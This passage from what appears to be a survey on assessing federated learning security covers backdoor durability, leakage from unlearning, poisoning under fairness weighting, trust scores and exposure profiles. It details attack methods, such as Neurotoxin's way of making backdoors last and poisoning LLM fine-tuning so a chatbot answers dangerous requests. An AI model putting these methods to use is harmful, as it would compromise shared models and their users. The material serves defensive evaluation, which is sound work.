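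Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, proposed measuring how long a backdoor lasts by its lifespan, the number of rounds until its success rate falls below a threshold, usually 50%. Their attack lasts longer because it avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, so later honest updates overwrite less of the backdoor. The attacker identifies these parameters as the small percentage with the largest changes in the last combined update.

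Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack, was tested on next-word prediction using Reddit posts, with 8,000 devices, 10 devices per round and norm bounding as the defense. An ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds, and Neurotoxin's after 67.

A longer lifespan lets an attacker manage with fewer devices. If the server picks $n$ of $N$ clients per round, $M$ malicious clients send an update about once every $N/(Mn)$ rounds. To renew a backdoor with lifespan $L$ before it fades, the attacker therefore needs about

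$$M = \frac{N}{nL}$$

devices. In the Reddit test that is 73 devices for the ordinary backdoor and 12 for Neurotoxin. The estimate favours the attacker, because it assumes that one update is enough to renew the backdoor. In the experiments, the attacker sent at least 40 poisoned updates.

*BackFed* measured lifespans more systematically. Attackers controlled 10% of clients for 300 rounds, and training then continued for 300 rounds without them. The table shows how many rounds the success rate stayed above 50%.

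| Aggregation rule | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Fixed trigger, FEMNIST | Rare inputs, CIFAR-10 | Rare inputs, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 263 | 48 | 0 | 198 |
| Norm bounding | 127 | 51 | 0 | 184 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 49 | 15 | 36 |
| Median | 6 | 0 | 26 | 50 |

A lifespan of 0 can mean that a backdoor was already below the threshold during the attack, rather than that it faded quickly afterward. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, for example, the rare-input backdoor had an average success rate of only 47% in the last 30 rounds of the attack. The server's learning rate may also explain some of the differences between rules. A low rate makes a backdoor slower to plant and slower to fade, and not all the rules compared use one.

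*BackFed*'s most durable attack, IBA, optimises its trigger against the current model. It lasted 299 rounds, the longest lifespan the test could record, under almost every rule. But on CIFAR-10 the trigger worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. A clean model could therefore stay above the 50% threshold indefinitely, and the test would count that as durability. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a backdoor that stayed strong for over 1,000 rounds after the attackers left. That attack also optimises its trigger, so its result should be compared with how often the trigger works on a clean model.

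A backdoor with a higher peak success rate can fade sooner. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of unusual events in surveillance video with four clients, one of them malicious. The attacker taught the model to ignore such events in poor light. Under FedAvg, attacking continuously gave a peak success rate of 77%, compared with 57% for attacking occasionally. But in the configuration that changed the fewest parameters, the continuous attack's success rate fell below 25% after 53 rounds, while the occasional attack's took 250 rounds. The continuous attack also lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.5 points on average, compared with 1.7 for the occasional attack. The success rates include events that a clean model would also miss in poor light.

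Durability also depends on how many poisoned updates the attackers sent. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) tests an attack that spreads different combinations of a trigger's pieces over many clients. After 120 clean rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 79.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the older distributed backdoor. But the new attack used 14 malicious clients, while the usual version of the older one uses four.

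Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. On CIFAR-10, using 14 attackers instead of one raised the success rate after 100 clean rounds by 58 points. Splitting the trigger among the same 14 attackers added only nine. In a separate test with four attackers, splitting the trigger lowered the success rate by 10 points when the pieces were close together and raised it by 17 when they were in the corners of the image. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no rounds without attackers, so they don't measure durability.

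### When a client leaves but its data can still leak

An honest client remains exposed after it leaves. Later training may overwrite some of what the model learned from the client's data, but anyone who saved an older model or update can still attack that copy. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after the client leaves, because nothing others later do with the released models can increase the client's epsilon.

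A client that leaves can also ask for its influence on the model to be removed. Federated unlearning tries to do this without retraining from scratch, but the removal can itself reveal data. Suppose a model depends on the sum of its clients' values, and deleting one client changes that sum from 50 to 38. Anyone who can work out both sums knows that the deleted client contributed 12.

*Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) compares models in this way to infer the labels of the deleted data. When clients held similar data, the attack was right every time after a whole client or class was removed. When a client deleted only 1% of its data, the success rate was between 62% and 93%.

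When a client leaves and its contribution is deleted, one of the remaining clients can be the attacker. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) studies ridge regression, a linear method in which the server can add or subtract a client's contribution exactly. A remaining client that sends updates and receives a new model after each one can work out what the server has stored, and then recover the deleted contribution. This contribution consists of combined statistics, which could be close to a single record if the departed client had only one.

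Unlearning is also hard to verify. As *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) explains, training is partly random, so an unlearned model differs from a retrained one even if unlearning worked. Testers often run a membership attack on the deleted records, but the attack may fail only because it is weak. An operator should also run the attack before the deletion. If it does no better than guessing then, its failure afterwards is not evidence that unlearning worked.

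### Personalised models

Personalisation removed most of a backdoor in the FEMNIST test described earlier, because the client had correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) tested ten personalisation methods and also found that ordinary backdoors often fade when clients train on clean data. But the paper's own attack, PFedBA, is designed to account for that training, and it worked better than the other attacks in every setting tested.

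Some methods share only the part of the model that extracts features and keep each client's final classification layers private. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) presents an attack on this design. The attacker poisons only the shared part and adds noise to their own classifier so that the backdoor works with many different classifiers. The attack's success rate was 94% on MNIST, 81% on Fashion-MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10.

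Personalisation helps against attackers who didn't expect it, so tests with ordinary backdoors overstate the protection. Testers also have to attack the clients' personalised models, because users never run the shared one. They need results for individual clients as well as an average, since a client with few relevant examples may keep a backdoor that others lose.

Personalisation can also increase leakage. A model fitted to one client's data makes attribute inference more accurate, so the client's protection depends on the personal model staying on the device.

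### Fairness objectives

A shared model may serve most clients well and a few badly. Fairness objectives give more weight to clients on whose data the model has a high loss. One common version, q-fair federated learning, minimises

$$\frac{F_1^{\,q+1} + F_2^{\,q+1} + \dots + F_m^{\,q+1}}{m\,(q+1)}$$

where $F_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $m$ is the number of clients. In the gradient of this objective, each client's ordinary gradient is multiplied by its loss to the power $q$. Suppose four clients have a loss of 1 and a fifth has a loss of 4. With $q = 0$, each has 20% of the weight. With $q = 1$, the fifth has 4/8, or 50%.

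This gives more weight to clients with poisoned data. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and some wrong label 0.01, a correctly labelled example has a loss of 0.11 and a mislabelled one has a loss of 4.6. With $q = 1$, a client with only such mislabelled examples gets about 44 times the weight of an honest client, even if it reports its loss truthfully.

Weighting clients by their loss also undermines defences that rely on update size. If clients apply the weighting themselves, the server receives only the product of the loss and the update, and a large product may come from an honest client with a high loss or from an attacker. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) had already described fairness and robustness as competing goals when clients differ, and proposed personalisation as a way to achieve both.

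Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested seven attacks with $q = 1$, adding four malicious clients to 10 honest ones in each round. With no defence, enlarged updates lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77% to 43%. A defence that filters updates by size rejected 22% to 36% of those from the honest clients with the highest losses, depending on the dataset, and only 61% to 69% of the malicious ones. The paper's defence also checks whether an update resembles a mixture of the updates expected from each class. It rejected at most 10% of those honest updates and at least 86% of the malicious ones, but it needs 20 trusted examples per class. An attack designed to pass its checks still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 66%.

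These tests don't show how much of the damage comes from the fairness objective, because they include no undefended run with the same attacks and ordinary weights. They also leave out label flipping, which should benefit most from the extra weight.

When all the attackers had left but the defence was still set for four malicious clients, it rejected honest ones instead. In the worst case, honest clients kept 61% of their fairness weight after screening, down from 84%. Accuracy stayed about the same, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the harm.

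### From a small classifier to a language model

Fine-tuning a language model changes both how exposed the system is and which metrics are needed to measure that exposure. Measuring overall accuracy and testing a fixed trigger no longer cover the main harms, since malicious clients can make a chatbot answer dangerous requests without making it less helpful otherwise. Privacy results don't carry over either, because the text-recovery tests showed that a model with a larger hidden dimension can expose more of the same clients' text.

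An experiment could isolate the effect of moving from classifiers to large language models by training both in the same federation, with the same attackers. *Neurotoxin* comes close by testing a small recurrent network and a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 on the same Reddit task. But both models predict words, so the comparison doesn't include a classifier, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

Language models are also trained in several stages, and a backdoor may survive some and not others. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which does not study federated learning, measures the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning on clean examples and again after reinforcement learning. The operator of a federation could also measure the success rate after each later stage, treating that stage as training without the attacker.

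### When a measurement expires

A proof states the conditions under which it stops applying, so an operator can calculate the limit in advance. Suppose the server clips every update to a length of at most $S$. A client with weight $p$ can then shift the average by at most $2pS$ compared with what an honest update would have done. If the operator tolerates a shift of $H$ per round, the assessment expires when any client's weight exceeds

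$$p = \frac{H}{2S}$$

With $S = 2$ and $H = 0.1$, the limit is 2.5%. A federation of 50 equal clients can lose at most ten of them and stay within that limit.

An attack test has no such formula. The accuracies under MinSum show that even a moderate change in the data can turn a weak attack into the strongest one, so the operator has to repeat the test with the new data rather than extrapolate from the old result.

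Raj P V and colleagues call for continuously checking a federated model for vulnerabilities, but repeating every test after every round would take too many resources. An operator can instead monitor a few numbers and repeat only the tests that a change affects.

| What to monitor | What to do when it changes |
|---|---|
| Number of clients, largest weight, dropout rate | Recalculate the bounds and the privacy cost, and repeat the poisoning and leakage tests if a limit is exceeded |
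| How much honest updates differ | Repeat poisoning tests, including attacks such as MinSum that hide among honest updates |
| Training method, learning rates, aggregation rule | Repeat poisoning tests and measure backdoor lifespans again |
| Objective, model or personalisation method | Choose the metrics again and repeat all tests |
| Deletion requests | Test what the models before and after the deletion reveal together |
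| Newly published attacks | Add them to the threat model and test them, even if the federation hasn't changed |

Secure aggregation makes the second row harder, but not impossible. Each client can submit the squared length of its update along with the update itself. From the two sums, the server can calculate

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 - \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \right\|^2$$

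without seeing any single update. If three clients send 1, 2 and 6, the server learns that the squares sum to 41 and the values to 9, which gives a variance of 13.7 − 9 = 4.7. A malicious client can lie about its length, so a stable figure doesn't prove that the data are stable, but a sudden rise is a reason to test again.

After removing a suspected attacker, an operator can restore a model from before that client's first update, or continue training and wait for any backdoor to fade. Waiting is safe only if the operator knows how long a backdoor lasts in its own set-up. In *BackFed*, a backdoor with a fixed trigger lasted 263 rounds with one combination of dataset and aggregation rule and zero rounds with another, so a published lifespan is a poor guide to how long to wait.

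## Can the threats be combined into one assessment of a deployment?

The tests described so far give results in different units: points of accuracy, success rates, shares of recovered sentences, and an epsilon. Several research groups have proposed ways to combine such results into one score for security or trustworthiness. A single score is convenient, but a system can score well even if it is badly exposed to one attack.

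### How FederatedTrust calculates a score

In *FederatedTrust*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) built a program that rates a federation's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. It computes 20 metrics from the model, the settings of the training software, a fact sheet about the project, and statistics from the clients, then converts each metric to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, on the metric for number of clients, a federation of ten gets 0 and one of a million gets 1.

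The program averages the results within each of six groups, called pillars: privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability (mostly documentation) and federation (how the system selects clients and combines updates). It then averages the six pillar scores to get the final score. Operators can change the weights, but according to the paper, good weights are hard to choose.

In two of the paper's five experiments, nine clients trained a model to detect attacks on internet-connected devices. The second of these replaced plain averaging with the median, added differential privacy with an epsilon of 4, balanced each client's data, picked more clients per round and used a larger network. The table omits accountability because its inputs were the same in both experiments.

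| | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Explainability | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Federation | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Total score | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The second set-up has a total of 0.68 despite a robustness score of only 0.36, and even 0.36 overstates its robustness. One of the four robustness metrics is ordinary accuracy, which is 0.98 here and supplies about two thirds of the 0.36 if the four count equally, as the published figures suggest. Another, certified robustness, estimates how much someone would have to alter an input to change the finished model's answer. It doesn't measure the damage malicious clients can do, because they attack during training.

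The program leaves out leakage from updates, defences against poisoning, and tests with actual attacks. Some of these take too much computation, and the training software doesn't record others.

The privacy pillar gives credit for using differential privacy even if the guarantee is very weak. In another experiment, adding differential privacy with an epsilon of 20 raised the pillar from 0.31 to 0.64, although the metric for the strength of the guarantee stayed at 0. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) suggests that this credit can be misleading. In the red-team exercise that de Carvalho Bertoli analysed, models with an epsilon of 10, an epsilon of 200 and no noise resisted the best membership attacks about equally well. Yet FederatedTrust would rate privacy a third of a point higher with an epsilon of 200 than with no noise.

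The five experiments show that the score changes when the settings do. None of them includes an attacker, so they don't show that a federation with a higher score suffers less harm. The paper reports a total of 0.56 for each of the first two experiments, but based on the pillar scores, the totals should differ by about 0.10, so at least one must be wrong.

*Assessing the Sustainability and Trustworthiness of Federated Learning Models* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) added a seventh pillar, sustainability. Extra clients lower the sustainability score because they use more energy, but they raise the robustness score in FederatedTrust. The method also assumes that clients report their statistics truthfully, so it is unsuitable for measuring what dishonest clients could do.

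### Newer scores

*CORTEX* (2025) covers AI systems in general and rates 29 groups of vulnerabilities. For each group, an assessor multiplies likelihood by impact, then combines the result with five ratings of the system's context in a weighted sum between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a system with moderately exposed interfaces and no red teaming is rated 0.60 for technical exposure. These ratings are judgements, so two assessors could score the same system differently. The method is better suited to deciding which vulnerabilities to examine first than to measuring exposure.

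*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) instead scores each member of a federation of organisations. The score reflects the member's compliance with policy, its fairness, how consistent its model's explanations are, and how unusual its update looks, and it also takes past rounds into account. The design includes an independent verifier, so the score doesn't rest only on members' self-reports. But an attacker could build up trust by behaving well for many rounds before it attacks.

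*General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a framework for groups of cooperating machines, combines the reliability of the model's confidence estimates, compliance with vehicle safety standards and epsilon into a single "trustworthiness" pillar. If a system has no data for this pillar, the framework leaves it out of the average. Suppose a system scores 0.8 on the other four pillars and would score 0.2 on trustworthiness. Its total is 0.68 if trustworthiness is reported and 0.80 if it isn't. The framework flags such totals as not directly comparable, but a buyer who sees only the number would think the system that didn't report trustworthiness was better.

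### What a single score can and can't do

A score helps a buyer with ten offers, or a regulator with hundreds of systems, decide which to examine first when they can't study each one in depth. Scores are most useful for tracking one system over time. The weights used to calculate the score stay the same from month to month, so a sudden drop is a reason to investigate, even if the score itself means little.

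Comparing different systems is harder, because the results first need a common scale. If a score drops by 0.1 for each unit of epsilon, raising epsilon from 1 to 3 lowers the score by 0.2, and so does raising it from 5 to 7. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first change raises the limit on an attacker's true positive rate from 0.27% to 2.0%, while the second raises it from 15% to 99.9%.

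The order of two systems can also depend on the weights. Both systems in this table are invented:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to poisoning | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Privacy | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Total with 30% for poisoning, 70% for privacy | 0.55 | 0.64 |

P ranks better than Q if poisoning has more than three sevenths of the weight (about 43%), and worse if it has less. The right weight depends on which harm the operator cares about more, so no experiment can determine it.

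The same reversal occurs in published scores. Li, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Evaluation Metrics*, scored training methods on accuracy, speed and fairness, but not on resistance to attack. With weights meant for institutions, FedAvg scored 0.79 and FedDyn with Proto, a personalised method, 0.67. With weights meant for smartphones, FedAvg scored 0.56 and FedDyn with Proto over 0.80. (The paper's stated weights give about 0.61 and 0.78 for smartphones, but the order reverses either way.) The reversal is reasonable because phones and institutions have different needs, but it would be a problem if a supplier chose the weights after seeing the results.

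Averages also hide severe weaknesses. A system that scores 0.9 against five threats and 0.1 against a sixth has an average of 0.77, but an attacker can choose the sixth. Using the lowest score avoids this, though it still requires a common scale. *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI* (2025) has a partial remedy. Hospitals must first meet fixed requirements, such as encryption and documented patient consent, however well they score on other factors. A weighted average of those other factors then determines how much noise protects each site's updates.

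The evidence is against using one measure to stand in for the rest. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* found that clients' trustworthiness scores had almost no correlation with their performance scores, usually below 0.1. Two of the robustness measures had a correlation above 0.5, so a total that included both would partly count the same thing twice.

### What official guidance offers

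NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives assessors a shared vocabulary, a classification of known attacks, and a list of defences with their limitations. An assessor can use it to check whether a threat model leaves out an important attack. NIST intends it as groundwork for later standards and practice guides. It doesn't provide a score or a threshold for acceptable exposure.

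NIST's testbed for privacy technologies is closer to an assessment method. It evaluates privacy through theoretical guarantees, empirical measurement and red teaming, and checks separately whether the results are still useful. In the exercise on genetic data, different privacy attacks had very different results:

- **Membership.** The best attack succeeded 80% of the time against the most vulnerable client's model.
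- **Subgroup.** Attackers who tried to tell whether an update included data from a hound were right about half the time, no better than guessing.
- **Reconstruction.** Attackers recovered less than 10% of the most identifying genes in soybean data. In a second test, on dog data, the AI model Claude and the research organisation MITRE separately reached up to 40% by taking better account of how the data were encoded.

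A single privacy score would combine an 80% success rate with one no better than chance. The exercise also showed that small datasets are hard to protect. Clients held data on roughly 50 to 200 individuals, and as NIST increased the noise, the models failed at their task long before membership attacks stopped working. NIST has published the soybean data and the testbed's code, which also works with many other tabular datasets.

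### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Secure aggregation reduces exposure to a curious server but can increase exposure to poisoning. A server that sees only the sum can't use the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, which all compare individual updates. Running such rules on encrypted updates would require general-purpose secure computation, which *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes as having prohibitive overhead.

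They propose checking only the size of each update, which is much simpler:

1. Each client shrinks its update to the permitted length and sends a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the client can no longer change the numbers, but the server can't read them.
2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the numbers in the envelope are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them.
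3. The server rejects any update without a valid proof.
4. The server combines the rest and learns only their sum. Commitments can be added together while still sealed, so a client can't prove one update and contribute another.

If each change in the three-client example were limited to 0.5, the honest changes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would pass, but A couldn't produce a valid proof for its malicious change of 30.

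Lycklama and colleagues also tested how well a limit on update size stops backdoors. Without a limit, one client could make the model read ordinary sevens as ones in a single round by making its update 30 times larger. A limit stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to it in three different ways. It also prevented the backdoor when the server picked the malicious client in every round, and it hardly reduced ordinary accuracy. But as in Shejwalkar's test, limits were much less effective for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style.

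RoFL therefore restores only one kind of inspection. The server still can't compare updates with each other or calculate how much each client contributed. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell Amat and Pejó, 2025) addresses both tasks with methods designed to preserve privacy.

An operator can also choose a middle course by aggregating updates in groups. If 100 clients form ten groups of ten, the server receives ten sums instead of one. A malicious update is easier to notice in a sum of ten updates than in a sum of 100, but each honest update is also less well hidden because it is combined with only nine others.

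### An exposure profile

An exposure profile is an alternative to a score. It lists each threat separately, with the assumed attacker, the metric, the tested result, any proven bound and the date of the test. The report behind each entry should contain the details needed to compare the result with other studies. Readers can use the date to check whether a later change in the federation has made the result obsolete.

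The test should match what the attacker would see. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which tests leakage and poisoning in the same system, recommends assessing the update that clients actually exchange. Its own privacy attacks don't do this, because they assume a single plain gradient step, while the system's clients train for a full pass over their data with a more complex method. The profile may also need several rows for one threat. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) measures membership leakage separately for four kinds of output, including each site's own results and the merged result.

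The first example is an invented phone keyboard with 20 million users. The server picks 5,000 phones per round and gives them equal weight. It uses secure aggregation, verifies that each update has a length of at most $S$, and adds noise to the sum. The total privacy cost is 0.25 in zCDP. **All figures and dates in the table are illustrative.**

| Threat | Assumed attacker | Metric | Tested result | Proven bound | Date |
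|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | 2,000 hijacked phones (0.01%) that write their own updates | Accuracy lost | 0.3 points | Each malicious phone picked shifts that round's average by at most $0.0004\,S$. No bound on accuracy | May 2026 |
| Backdoor on a rare phrase | The same phones | Success rate minus that of a clean model | 22 points | None | May 2026 |
| Membership of a user | Anyone with the released model | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 0.2% | 0.86% | August 2026 |
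| Recovery of typed text | Server that only observes | Sentences recovered exactly from one round's sum | 0 of 1,000 | None, because the server sees the sum before it adds noise | August 2026 |
| Inflated contribution score | Not applicable: users receive no payment | | | | |

The second is an invented consortium of ten hospitals with equal amounts of data, all of which take part in every round. The server reads each update, uses a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter, and adds no noise. **All figures and dates in this table are illustrative too.**

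| Threat | Assumed attacker | Metric | Tested result | Proven bound | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | One hijacked hospital, active in every round | Accuracy lost overall and at the worst-affected hospital | 3 points and 9 points | Squared error in each round is at most 0.84 times the variance of honest updates. No bound on accuracy | June 2026 |
| Backdoor on a rare condition | The same hospital | Success rate minus that of a clean model | 61 points | None | June 2026 |
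| Membership of a patient | Another hospital that keeps every shared model | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 14% | None | September 2026 |
| Recovery of patient records | Server that only observes | Share of records recovered exactly from one update | 35% | None | September 2026 |
| Inflated contribution score | One hospital that manipulates its updates | Share of a fixed payment, compared with honest behaviour | Not tested | None | |

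"Not tested" and "not applicable" mean different things, and neither should count as zero exposure. The two membership inference results aren't directly comparable, because the keyboard's operator can test millions of non-members, while the hospitals have too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The profile also shows the trade-offs of a change. Suppose the hospitals adopt secure aggregation with size proofs. The server could no longer recover records from a single hospital's update, so the operator would have to repeat the recovery test on the sum of the updates. But the server could no longer use the trimmed mean, and its bound would no longer apply. The new bound would allow one malicious hospital to shift the average by up to $0.2\,S$ per round, 500 times as much as one phone at the same limit. If the operator used a single score, the gain in privacy could cancel out the loss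 in robustness and leave the score unchanged.

A buyer can still use profiles to choose a system by setting a maximum for each row and rejecting any system that exceeds one. If two systems pass and one is at least as good in every row under the same assumptions, the buyer can choose that one. If each is better in different rows, the buyer has to decide which harm matters more. With a weighted score, whoever chose the weights has already made that decision.
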